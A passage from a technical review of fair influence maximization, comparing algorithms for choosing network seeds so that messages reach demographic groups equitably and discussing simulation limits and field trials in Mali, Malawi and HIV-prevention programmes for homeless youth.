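| Two-group stochastic block | 39 points | 24 points | 2.1 points |
| Two joined graphs | 7.1 points | 0.7 points | 0.6 points |
| BlogCatalog | 1.2 points | 0.7 points | 0.6 points |
| Flickr | 13.8 points | 9.2 points | 2.0 points |

At the higher probability, requiring equal shares clearly widened the gap on every graph except BlogCatalog. At the lower probability, the gaps were below the authors' threshold for a lasting effect.

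On the stochastic block graph, even a free choice of shares left a gap of 24 points, probably because the groups differ in link density. With the link probabilities given above, a member of the denser group would pass the message to about 1.5 people in their own group on average, compared with 0.5 in the sparser group. A few informed people can therefore start a large cascade in the denser group, while cascades in the sparser group die out. Moving seeds from one group to the other cannot overcome this difference, although it would be enough in the additive model.

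### Raising the lowest reach

The smaller group can be the one with the advantage, in which case a planner who corrects for group size alone would help the wrong group. Becker, D'Angelo and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness in Influence Maximization through Randomization*, simulated a densely linked core of 50 people and a sparser periphery of 150. With five seeds and an activation probability of 0.05, an algorithm that maximizes total reach put most of the seeds in the core. On average, members of the core had a more than 25% chance of receiving the message, compared with about 5% for members of the periphery.

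Maximin chooses seeds to raise the reach of whichever group is worst off, but greedy selection loses its guarantee under this rule because added seeds no longer have diminishing returns. Tsang and colleagues show this with four people who have no links, in two groups of two. With one seed in each group, the worst-off group's reach is 50%. A third seed leaves that minimum at 50%, and a fourth raises it to 100%. Because the fourth seed adds more than the third, a method that judges each seed by its immediate effect can choose badly.

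The algorithm instead sets a target reach for each group and checks whether one seed set can meet all the targets, then raises or lowers the targets until it finds the highest feasible level. To check a set of targets, it first allows fractional seeds, such as 0.3 of one person and 0.7 of another. It builds these fractions up in small steps, favoring people who would help the groups furthest below target, then rounds them to whole seeds. If the budget is large compared with the number of groups, each group gets at least about 63% of its target. An earlier practical algorithm guaranteed about 40%.

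Tsang and colleagues tested it on four networks of 60 to 70 homeless young people in a large American city, drawn from work on HIV prevention. They chose 15 seeds, set the activation probability to 0.1 and compared groups by birth sex, gender identity, race and sexual orientation. Greedy selection left one sexual-orientation group with a reach close to zero, because it gave that group a seed in only one run. The algorithm for the diversity rule reduced violations of that rule by about 55% to 65%. Its lowest group reach was also almost as high as that of the maximin algorithm, which did poorly on the diversity rule. This fits their warning above about poorly connected groups.

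In these networks, fairness reduced total reach by about 5% to 13%. But the 15 seeds made up almost a quarter of the young people, and seeds always receive the message, so no choice of seeds could have eliminated most of the reach.

Tsang and colleagues also used 20 synthetic networks that model an obesity-prevention programme in the Antelope Valley in California, with 500 people and 25 seeds each. Maximin between regions reduced total reach by more than 28%, while the reduction in the other single-attribute comparisons was less than 17%. For gender, greedy selection gave the less-reached group slightly higher reach than maximin did, because men and women were already well mixed. When groups combined region and ethnicity, there was one group that greedy selection did not reach in any run.

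### A faster method for maximin

The algorithm of Tsang and colleagues is slow. When Becker and colleagues ran it on random networks of only 200 people, with each person as a separate group, it took 194 seconds, while an efficient greedy algorithm took 0.7 seconds. *Efficient Approximation Algorithms for Fair Influence Maximization under Maximin Constraint*, released in 2025 and revised in 2026, presents a method that can handle much larger networks.

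In the first step, IMM makes a separate list of k people for each group, chosen to reach as many of that group's members as possible. The people on each list can belong to any group. Reach within a single group also has diminishing returns, so IMM's guarantee of about 63% applies to each list.

The second step merges the lists in one of two ways. Uniform selection takes the first person from every list, then the second, and so on. With two groups, each group gets at least half of the seeds on its list. Because returns diminish, those seeds achieve at least half of the full list's reach. Uniform selection therefore guarantees that the reach of the least-reached group is at least about 32% of the best possible value with two groups and 21% with three.

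The alternative, greedy merging, compares the next person on each list and picks the one who raises the lowest reach most. It guarantees about 63%, but only if there are no links between the groups. In tests on seven networks, it usually did better than uniform selection, even though the guarantee didn't apply to them.

On a network of 168,100 users of the streaming service Twitch, choosing 50 seeds took about 45 minutes, while ordinary greedy selection for the lowest reach took nearly 14 hours. The results were similar, and IMM, which ignores groups, did only slightly worse. The two age groups in this network were nearly equal in size and well linked. The methods differed more on networks with one small group, which IMM tended to neglect. But a dense network could help even when one group was small. On Facebook networks from two universities, where faculty made up 10% to 12% of people, IMM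 raised the lowest reach more than uniform selection did.

### Using a lottery

Sometimes every fixed choice of seeds is unfair to someone. Becker and colleagues give the example of two people, each of whom has a 50% chance of passing a message to the other. If only one of them can be a seed, the other has a 50% chance of receiving the message. If a coin toss decides who is the seed, each person has a 75% chance of receiving the message before the coin is tossed.

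A lottery also makes the optimization easier. The algorithm repeatedly solves an ordinary influence maximization problem, giving more weight to members of groups that have done badly so far. Each round produces a seed set, and the lottery picks one of these sets at random. The lowest expected reach of any group is then at least about 63% of the best possible value, less a small sampling error, even if there are more groups than seeds. When the algorithm must choose a single seed set instead of a lottery, and each person is a separate group, no fast algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the best result unless P = NP.

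The disadvantage of the lottery is that a campaign happens only once, so after the coin toss one of the two people again has only a 50% chance. Becker and colleagues therefore also measured fairness after drawing a single seed set. On the Antelope Valley networks, with groups defined by region, gender and ethnicity together, these single sets still reached more of the least-reached group than the competing methods did at most budgets. Total reach was very close to that of ordinary influence maximization. With groups defined by gender alone, fairness was almost identical before and after the draw, so the lottery added little.

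### Maximizing welfare

Welfare functions keep the diminishing returns that maximin lacks, so greedy selection retains its guarantee, but welfare is hard to estimate quickly. In *Scalable Fair Influence Maximization*, Rui, Wang and colleagues use the welfare function described earlier, which raises each group's reach to a power α, here between 0 and 1. If α is 1/2 and a group's true reach is 10%, its welfare term uses the square root of 0.10, which is about 0.32. But if half of the estimates are 0% and half are 20%, the average of their square roots is only about 0.22. Raising an estimated reach to the power α therefore gives values that are too low on average.

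The FIMM algorithm rewrites the fractional power as a series of whole powers of the share that the message misses. Whole powers have a standard estimate that is correct on average. FIMM calculates it from reverse-reachable sets, the random backward searches described earlier, which it counts separately for each group. FIMM can therefore choose seeds greedily without running new simulations for each candidate, and it is guaranteed to achieve close to 63% of the best possible welfare. Earlier work had applied this kind of welfare function only to networks of a few hundred people.

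High welfare does not necessarily mean a small gap. Du and colleagues adapted FIMM to their additive model with α = 1/2. On the stochastic block graphs, it lowered the gap from 2.23 to 1.59 and reduced the total by about 8%. Logarithmic welfare, which gives inequality more weight, lowered the gap to 0.93 and reduced the total by 19%. Giving each group an equal share of seeds lowered the gap further, to 0.73, and reduced the total by 22%. Because the methods with smaller gaps also had lower totals, the gap alone is not enough to rank them.

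### Weighing reach and fairness at each pick

*Fair Influence Maximization in Hypergraphs* applies a similar compromise to networks where one link can join many people, such as everyone in a group conversation. In its model, at each step, each informed person picks one of their groups at random and tries to inform everyone in it. The method, FIMH, estimates how each candidate seed would affect total reach and disparity, and rescales both to run from 0 to 1. It then picks the candidate closest to the ideal of highest reach and lowest disparity. The first pick uses reach alone, because a seed set that reaches nobody has no disparity.

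The tests used seven hypergraphs, including school contact records and restaurant reviews. On average, FIMH reached 98% as many people as the best method on each hypergraph. FIMH lowered disparity by an average of 24% compared with MIE, the conventional method that tended to have the widest reach. The reduction was only 3% on one hypergraph and 41% on another. The 41% reduction was on a school network where the message hardly spread, so it mostly reflects who the seeds were.

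The results also confirm that evenly distributed seeds do not ensure an even spread. On the hypergraphs where the message spread widely, a method called HADP distributed its seeds about as evenly as FIMH did, but had one of the largest disparities in reach. The groups in these tests were communities that an algorithm detected from the links. Groups defined by gender or age usually overlap more in a network, so FIMH might behave differently with them.

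### How large can the price of fairness be?

In theory, fairness can reduce the expected number of people reached by an arbitrarily large factor. Becker and colleagues prove this for demographic parity with a network split into two halves. One person in the first half has a link that never fails to everyone in the second, there are no other links, and each person counts as a separate group. With 1,000 people and one seed, seeding the well-connected person informs 501 people. Parity requires everyone to have the same chance of receiving the message, but people in the first half can receive it only by being seeds. Even if the seed is chosen by lottery, that shared chance cannot exceed 1 in 500, so the expected total is at most two people.

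This proof relies on groups of one, but the same thing can happen with two large groups. Suppose 500 people have no links, and 500 others include one person whose message always reaches the rest. A single seed can inform at most 1 in 500 of the isolated group. Parity limits the other group to the same share, so the expected total is at most two people instead of 500. The loss is this large because one group is almost impossible to reach and parity requires holding back the other.

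Tsang and colleagues prove that maximin and the diversity rule can also reduce total reach by an unlimited factor as networks grow. For a given network, however, the factor is limited if the planner uses all k seeds, because total reach is then at least k and cannot exceed the population n. Becker and colleagues use this to show that the best possible total is never more than n/k times the total under their maximin lotteries. This limit does not apply to parity, because parity can require leaving seeds unused.

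To measure how much total reach is lost to fairness in practice, Becker and colleagues (2023) built candidate seed sets, some with high total reach and others with high reach in one particular group. They then used linear programming to find the lottery over these sets with the highest total reach, subject to a limit on the gap between groups. The table compares their results with those for maximin and the diversity rule.

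| Source | Network and groups | Requirement | Total reach lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsang and colleagues | Homeless young people, single attributes | Maximin or diversity rule | 5–13% |
| Tsang and colleagues | Antelope Valley, regions | Maximin | over 28% |
| *Efficient Approximation Algorithms* | University of Vermont, faculty and students | Maximin, greedy merging | 0.3% |
| *Efficient Approximation Algorithms* | Network of proteins, smallest group 3% | Maximin, greedy merging | 15% |
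| Becker and colleagues | Antelope Valley, 15 groups by gender and region | Equal expected reach | 40–45% |
| Becker and colleagues | Same | Small gap allowed | 15–19% |
| Becker and colleagues | Facebook, two groups | Gap 77% smaller than with greedy selection | 1% |
| Becker and colleagues | Same | Gap 93% smaller than with greedy selection | 45% |

In the Facebook results, removing about three-quarters of the gap barely reduced total reach, but removing most of the rest reduced it by almost half. On the Antelope Valley networks, greedy selection left a gap of about 50 points between the best-reached and worst-reached groups. Allowing a gap of 7 to 8 points instead of requiring equality cut the loss in total reach by more than half.

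The finding that fairness often reduces total reach only slightly in practice therefore depends on tolerating some disparity, and on the groups involved. On networks of people, the two-step method with greedy merging lost less than 3% of total reach with 50 seeds. It lost more than 10% only on networks of enzymes and proteins, which have very small minority groups. Reaching a small, poorly connected social group could reduce total reach just as much. Becker and colleagues also report networks where no algorithm they tested achieved both a small gap between groups and a wide reach.

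### Adding links instead of changing seeds

If a group is hard to reach because few links lead to it, a planner could add links, for instance through friend recommendations. Bashardoust and colleagues do this for networks in which everyone may have information to share, such as job openings, so there is no single set of seeds to choose. They look for new links that raise the lowest probability of a message reaching one person from another. On real social networks, a few well-chosen links raised this probability for the least-advantaged people over five times as much as random links did. Targeted links also reduced the gap in advantage between individuals by over 82%. Because these figures compare individuals, they do not show how much a gap between groups, such as men and women, would shrink. The approach also assumes that people will accept and use the suggested links.

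### Comparisons with embedding methods

Du and colleagues and Becker and colleagues tested no embedding methods, and neither did the papers that introduced the two-step and hypergraph methods. At least four other papers ran both embedding methods and methods that work directly on the graph on the same networks.

| Comparison | Graph method | Embedding method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khajehnejad and colleagues, 2020 | Algorithm of Tsang and colleagues | Adversarial embedding with Fair Selection | Embedding reached more people on both networks and had lower disparity on one |
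| Lin and colleagues, 2023 | Several, including choosing the best-connected people | Adversarial embedding | Embedding reached the fewest people on all three networks |
| Feng and colleagues, 2023 | Maximin, welfare and integer programming | Adversarial embedding and CrossWalk | A method trained on past cascades did best overall |
| Saxena, Yadav and colleagues, 2025 | Proportional seeds, best-connected people in each group | CrossWalk | Proportional seeds did at least as well on lowest reach on three of five datasets |

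Only the 2020 comparison clearly favors an embedding, and the researchers who developed that embedding ran the comparison. The 2025 results are the most direct test of whether an embedding improves on a simple seed quota.

The two-step method and the adversarial embedding were both tested on Facebook networks from the University of Vermont and the University of California, Santa Cruz, but the results can't be compared because the tests used different activation probabilities, which makes the message spread differently. For the embedding, Lin and colleagues set the probability to 0.01 on every link. In the tests of the two-step method, it was one divided by the recipient's number of neighbours. It would be easy to run both methods with the same probability.

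## Would these results hold in real campaigns?

Almost all the results so far come from simulated cascades on recorded networks. A few field trials have used network data to choose real seeds, and one of them, in Mali, compared the results for women and men and documented harm. That trial chose its seeds in a different way, though, and no one seems to have published a field trial of seeds chosen on an embedding. *Diffusion Model Agnostic Social Influence Maximization in Hyperbolic Space* (2025), a paper on choosing seeds by their position in an embedding, reports experiments on five network datasets. The evidence that such seeds harm some groups, and that the remedies help, therefore comes from simulation.

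### A trial that compared women and men

Beaman and Dillon (2017), in *Diffusion of Agricultural Information within Social Networks*, studied how advice on composting spread in 52 villages where men and women farm separate plots. They trained four farmers in each village and gave each of them four wall calendars with instructions, one to keep and three to pass on. Each village was randomly assigned one of three ways of choosing these farmers:

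- In 23 villages, the researchers chose them at random, and about half were women.
- In 15 villages, they chose the two best-connected households in the women's network and the two best-connected in the men's.
- In 14 villages, they chose the households with the highest betweenness, which measures how often a household lies on the shortest path between two others. They then picked a man or a woman from each household at random.

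A month later, they gave farmers in every household a ten-question quiz. Average knowledge did not differ significantly between the three sets of villages, so choosing central people brought no measurable gain. But the gap between women and men was 10% larger in the betweenness villages than in the random ones. This difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.10). The difference between the betweenness villages and those that used the best-connected households was much clearer (p = 0.003).

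By design, about half of the trained farmers were women under all three rules, so the number of female seeds is unlikely to explain the result, but their positions in the network might. The survey used to choose seeds recorded links between households, not individuals, so a woman from a central household could have few links of her own. The women trained in the betweenness villages had lower betweenness than those trained in the villages that used the best-connected households, but higher eigenvector centrality, a measure that gives more weight to links with well-connected people. The larger gap may therefore come from choosing central people in general and not from betweenness itself.

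Most of the inequality was present whichever rule the researchers used. Among untrained farmers, calendars reached 23% of the men's groups and 5% of the women's, where a group is all the men or all the women in one household. On average, only two of the 12 calendars passed on in each village went to women. The trial shows a gap in information but not how much women lost because of it, since the returns to composting vary widely between farmers.

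### HIV prevention among homeless young people

Several trials in the United States have used algorithms to choose peer leaders, young people who encourage others to take HIV tests and use condoms. *Pilot Testing an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm That Selects Homeless Youth Peer Leaders* (Rice, Petering and colleagues, 2016) followed 62 homeless young people, 11 of whom became leaders. The share who had taken an HIV test in the past six months rose from 58% to 82% after one month and was 76% after three. Condom use hardly changed. Only 38 of the 62 took part in the last survey, and the pilot had no comparison group, so the rise in testing may have had other causes.

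*Artificial Intelligence for Low-Resource Communities* (2019) describes pilots of two algorithms, HEALER and DOSIM, which plan for uncertainty about the network and how influence spreads through it. They performed 160% better than the usual practice of choosing the most popular young people.

A larger trial enrolled 713 young people at drop-in centres. *Preliminary Results from a Peer-Led, Social Network Intervention, Augmented by Artificial Intelligence* (2020) compares leaders chosen by an algorithm, leaders chosen for their popularity, and observation without leaders. Each centre went through all three conditions, at least six months apart. Condomless anal sex fell fastest when the algorithm chose the leaders, though the young people also improved over time when leaders were chosen for their popularity.

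HIV testing and knowledge also rose among the peer leaders, who made up 20% of participants in the two conditions that had leaders. Being a seed was therefore itself beneficial, and a group with few leaders would get less of that benefit even if the message reached everyone equally.

These outcomes are averages over all participants, so they don't show whether the small groups that greedy selection neglected in Tsang and colleagues' simulations also gained less in practice.

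### One probability for every link

Most simulations give every link the same activation probability, usually a round number such as 0.01 or 0.1. Chowdhary and colleagues tried several values, but applied each one to the whole network. In Mali, among farmers with a direct link to a trained farmer, 40% of the men's groups received a calendar, compared with 13% of the women's. A simulation with a single probability would not reproduce this difference, and a seed selection method tuned on that simulation would not account for it.

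The calendars also violate the independent cascade's assumption that each attempt to pass on a message is independent. A farmer with three calendars who gives one to a neighbour has fewer left for everyone else. The model fits spoken advice better, because a farmer can repeat it to any number of people.

Using a single activation probability can also give misleading results if the value is wrong. In the synthetic graph with groups of 150 and 350 people, placing 14 of 40 seeds in the smaller group gives both groups a reach of about 10% at a probability of 0.03. If the true probability is 0.10, the same seeds reach about 15% of the smaller group and 27% of the larger one, because a higher probability increases reach most in the larger, more densely linked group. These are rough estimates that treat each seed as an average member of its group.

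Research on robust influence maximization looks for seeds that do reasonably well even if the model is wrong. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Influence Maximization*, found that uncertainty about the probabilities can greatly affect performance. A separate paper with the same title, *Robust Influence Maximization* (2016), starts from a set Σ of possible models, one of which is true, and chooses the seed set S that maximizes

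$$\rho(S) = \min_{\sigma \in \Sigma} \frac{\sigma(S)}{\sigma(S^*_\sigma)},$$

where $S^*_\sigma$ is the best seed set if σ is the true model. A value of 0.8 means that S achieves at least 80% of the best possible reach whichever model is true.

Both papers concern total reach. One could adapt the idea to choose seeds that minimize the largest gap between groups over a range of probabilities. No one seems to have published a study of how group gaps change when the assumed probabilities are wrong. Recent work on fairness still tends to use one model of spread, and *Fair Influence Maximization in Hypergraphs* leaves other models to future research.

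### When one contact is not enough

In the independent cascade, a single contact can pass on the message. This is plausible for news of a job opening, but people may want to hear from several others before they try something costly or unfamiliar. Researchers call this complex contagion.

Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, tested the idea in 200 villages in Malawi. They promoted pit planting, a method of growing maize that was largely unknown there, by training two farmers in each village. They used four ways of choosing the two farmers, each in 50 villages:

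| How they chose the two farmers | Usual position in the network |
|---|---|
| Simulated spread in which farmers typically need two informed contacts | Both central |
| Simulated spread in which one contact is typically enough | One central, one farther out |
| Simulated spread with two contacts, using distances between homes instead of network data | Close together, neither central |
| Agricultural officers chose as they normally would | In between |

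After three years, about 11% of farmers used pit planting in the villages with two central seeds. Adoption was three percentage points lower in the villages where the officers had chosen the seeds, though this difference was statistically significant only in the second year. In 45% of the officers' villages, nobody except the trained farmers had adopted the method. The villages with two central seeds were 56% more likely to have at least one other farmer adopt it.

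Farmers who knew both trained farmers were more likely to learn about pit planting and adopt it than those who knew only one. This supports complex contagion, although Beaman and colleagues caution that central seeds may have helped for other reasons. The main comparisons are between villages, not between groups within them.

The number of informed contacts people need before they accept a message can change which seeds are fair. Suppose everyone in the six-person network always accepts the message once two of their contacts have it, but not before. With persons 3 and 5 as seeds, the two groups' expected reaches differed by only four points in the independent cascade. Under the new rule, these seeds inform only person 4, so the message reaches 33% of the triangle group and 67% of the chain group. With persons 1 and 4 as seeds, it reaches the whole triangle group but only person 4 in the chain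 group.

Crossing between groups also becomes much harder. In the synthetic graph, only about 5% of the smaller group's members have two or more links to the larger group. Clustering adds to the difficulty because it spreads seeds out to inform different people, while complex contagion requires seeds that share contacts. In the original tests of the adversarial embedding and CrossWalk, one contact was enough, so those tests provide no evidence about complex contagion.

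### Incomplete network data

The embedding experiments treat the recorded network as complete, but collecting network data is expensive. Beaman and colleagues call their method a proof of concept, not meant to be practical at scale. Their cheaper substitute, the distance between homes, did not predict well who knew whom. In Mali, the data covered more than 80% of households, but the researchers chose seeds in 2010 and 2011 using links recorded in 2008.

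Links missing from survey data matter most if more of them are missing in one group than in another. That group then looks sparser than it is, and clustering tends to give sparse groups fewer seeds. People missing from the data altogether cannot become seeds. They also don't count in the measured reach, so a campaign that doesn't reach an isolated part of a group can appear fairer than it is.

CrossWalk depends heavily on the few links between groups. The synthetic graph has about 53 of these, so a survey that missed a fifth of all links at random would miss about 11 of them. It would miss more if it tended to leave out casual acquaintances, and if casual acquaintances were more likely than close friends to be from different groups.

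Saxena and colleagues also point out that methods that add links to the adjacency matrix before learning an embedding need the whole network in advance, which makes them unsuitable for large networks that keep changing. A campaign could instead update its network data as it proceeds. In the pilots with homeless young people, peer leaders provided a lot of information about newer friendships, which the algorithms could use to choose later leaders.

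### Missing or guessed group labels

Adversarial embedding, Fair Selection and CrossWalk all require data on who belongs to which group. Saxena and colleagues wrote in 2022 that social media profiles often lack attributes such as gender, and that they knew of no fair method for social networks that worked without group data.

The law can also restrict use of these labels. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Fair*, point to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which protects data on racial origin, political opinions and religious beliefs. Political leaning defines the groups in the Twitter graph used to test CrossWalk, so a campaign in the EU might need users' explicit consent to use the method this way.

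Guessing group labels is risky. Suppose a planner guesses everyone's group in the synthetic graph and is right for 80% of each group. The planner would put 190 people in the smaller group, but only 120 of them belong there. Because each guessed group mixes members of both real groups, the measured gap in reach is only a little over half the true gap.

Guessing group membership also weakens any correction. Under the link counts reported in 2020, giving the smaller group about 18 of 40 seeds would roughly equalize reach. But if the planner picks 18 seeds at random from people guessed to be in the smaller group and 22 from those guessed to be in the larger one, only 13 or 14 of the 40 actually belong to the smaller group. That leaves a gap in reach of about five percentage points, compared with seven if the planner had only allocated seeds in proportion to group size.

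Recent methods for fair graph learning aim to work with few or no demographic labels, but they have been tested on classification, not seed selection. *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents FairGLite, which first predicts missing labels from the network and people's other attributes. It then learns to remove group information from the embedding, giving more weight to people whose predicted group is more certain.

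Tests of FairGLite hid 40% of the group labels used for training and validation on four networks, with groups defined by age, region or country. On a network of credit card holders, FairGLite's gap in positive predictions between groups was 3.5 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for an ordinary graph neural network. Its accuracy was also lower, at 74.3% compared with 78.1%. On one of two samples from the social network Pokec, FairGKD, which does not infer group labels, had a slightly smaller gap than FairGLite, though the difference was well within the variation between runs.

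The labels in this test were missing at random. According to the paper, disadvantaged people may be more likely to withhold their group for fear of discrimination. That would be a harder case, because people with known labels would differ from those with missing labels.

Grad2Fair uses no group labels, real or predicted. Zhu and colleagues noticed that the gradients from a classifier's mistakes, which show how strongly each mistake pushes the model to change, can differ between groups. Their method uses these gradients to decide which people should count for more in training. But on one of the Pokec samples, the gradients of the two groups overlapped completely, so they gave little information about group membership. The method also does not transfer directly to choosing seeds, because that task has no correct label for each person and so no mistakes to learn from.

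In an earlier study, *Impact Of Missing Data Imputation On The Fairness And Accuracy Of Graph Node Classifiers*, Mansoor, Ali and colleagues (2022) deleted attributes from six datasets and filled them in by four methods. The choice of method affected both fairness and accuracy. Some of the classifiers they tested were built on FairWalk and CrossWalk embeddings, but the study did not involve choosing seeds either.

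A planner can avoid using group labels by raising the lowest chance that any individual has of receiving the message. *Fast algorithms to improve fair information access in networks* (2024) studies this version of maximin. An existing method also does well on total reach, but its repeated simulations limit the size of network it can handle.

Whether this helps a disadvantaged group depends on who is hardest to reach. In the synthetic graph, two or three members of the smaller group are expected to have no links, while the larger group probably has no isolated members, so the rule would give its first seeds to the smaller group. If isolated people were equally common in both groups, the rule could barely change the gap between them.

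### Gaps for combinations of attributes

Equal reach by gender and equal reach by age do not guarantee equal reach for older women. Suppose a message reaches 160 of 800 people as follows:

| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 40 of 150 (27%) | 80 of 450 (18%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |
| Older | 0 of 50 (0%) | 40 of 150 (27%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| All | 40 of 200 (20%) | 120 of 600 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |

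A campaign could reach the same share of women as men, and the same share of younger people as older people, without reaching any older women. Every disparity measure computed separately for gender and age would then be zero.

One remedy is to treat each combination as a group. The definitions used by Tsang and colleagues let a person belong to several groups, so a planner can protect women, older people and older women at the same time. However, the number of combinations grows quickly. Two genders, six age groups and 36 regions make 432 combinations, more than ten times a budget of 40 seeds. Many would contain few people, so their measured reach would depend largely on chance. A planner therefore has to decide in advance which combinations matter most, such as those at greatest risk of HIV.

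### Groups that stand in for disadvantage

The embedding tests often define groups by convenient labels rather than known sources of disadvantage. In the Rice University network, the groups are students aged 18 or 19 and students aged 20. Students join the better-connected group when they turn 20, so a gap between the two is weak evidence of lasting exclusion. Conservatives are the smallest group in the Twitter graph's sample of users, but this does not show that they are disadvantaged elsewhere. The ages and genders in the Digg data were assigned at random, so they have no social meaning.

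Such labels can still show whether a method balances reach between parts of a network, but the results may not carry over to groups that are separated differently. Chowdhary and colleagues found that seeds chosen without group labels produced the most unequal access at moderate homophily. Greedy seeds gave fairly equal access in very integrated and very segregated networks. By contrast, Ali and colleagues found that disparity kept rising as links between groups became rarer. A remedy tested only on a highly segregated synthetic graph may therefore perform differently in a real community.

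The simulations only partly represent the disadvantage women had in the Mali trial. Women had 6.7 contacts on average, about 30% fewer than the 9.5 men had, although both the paper's text and J-PAL's summary of the trial, *Diffusion of Agricultural Information within Social Networks*, give the difference as 63%. Choosing seeds who are closer to women can compensate for missing contacts, but it cannot make those seeds share what they have with women as readily as with men.
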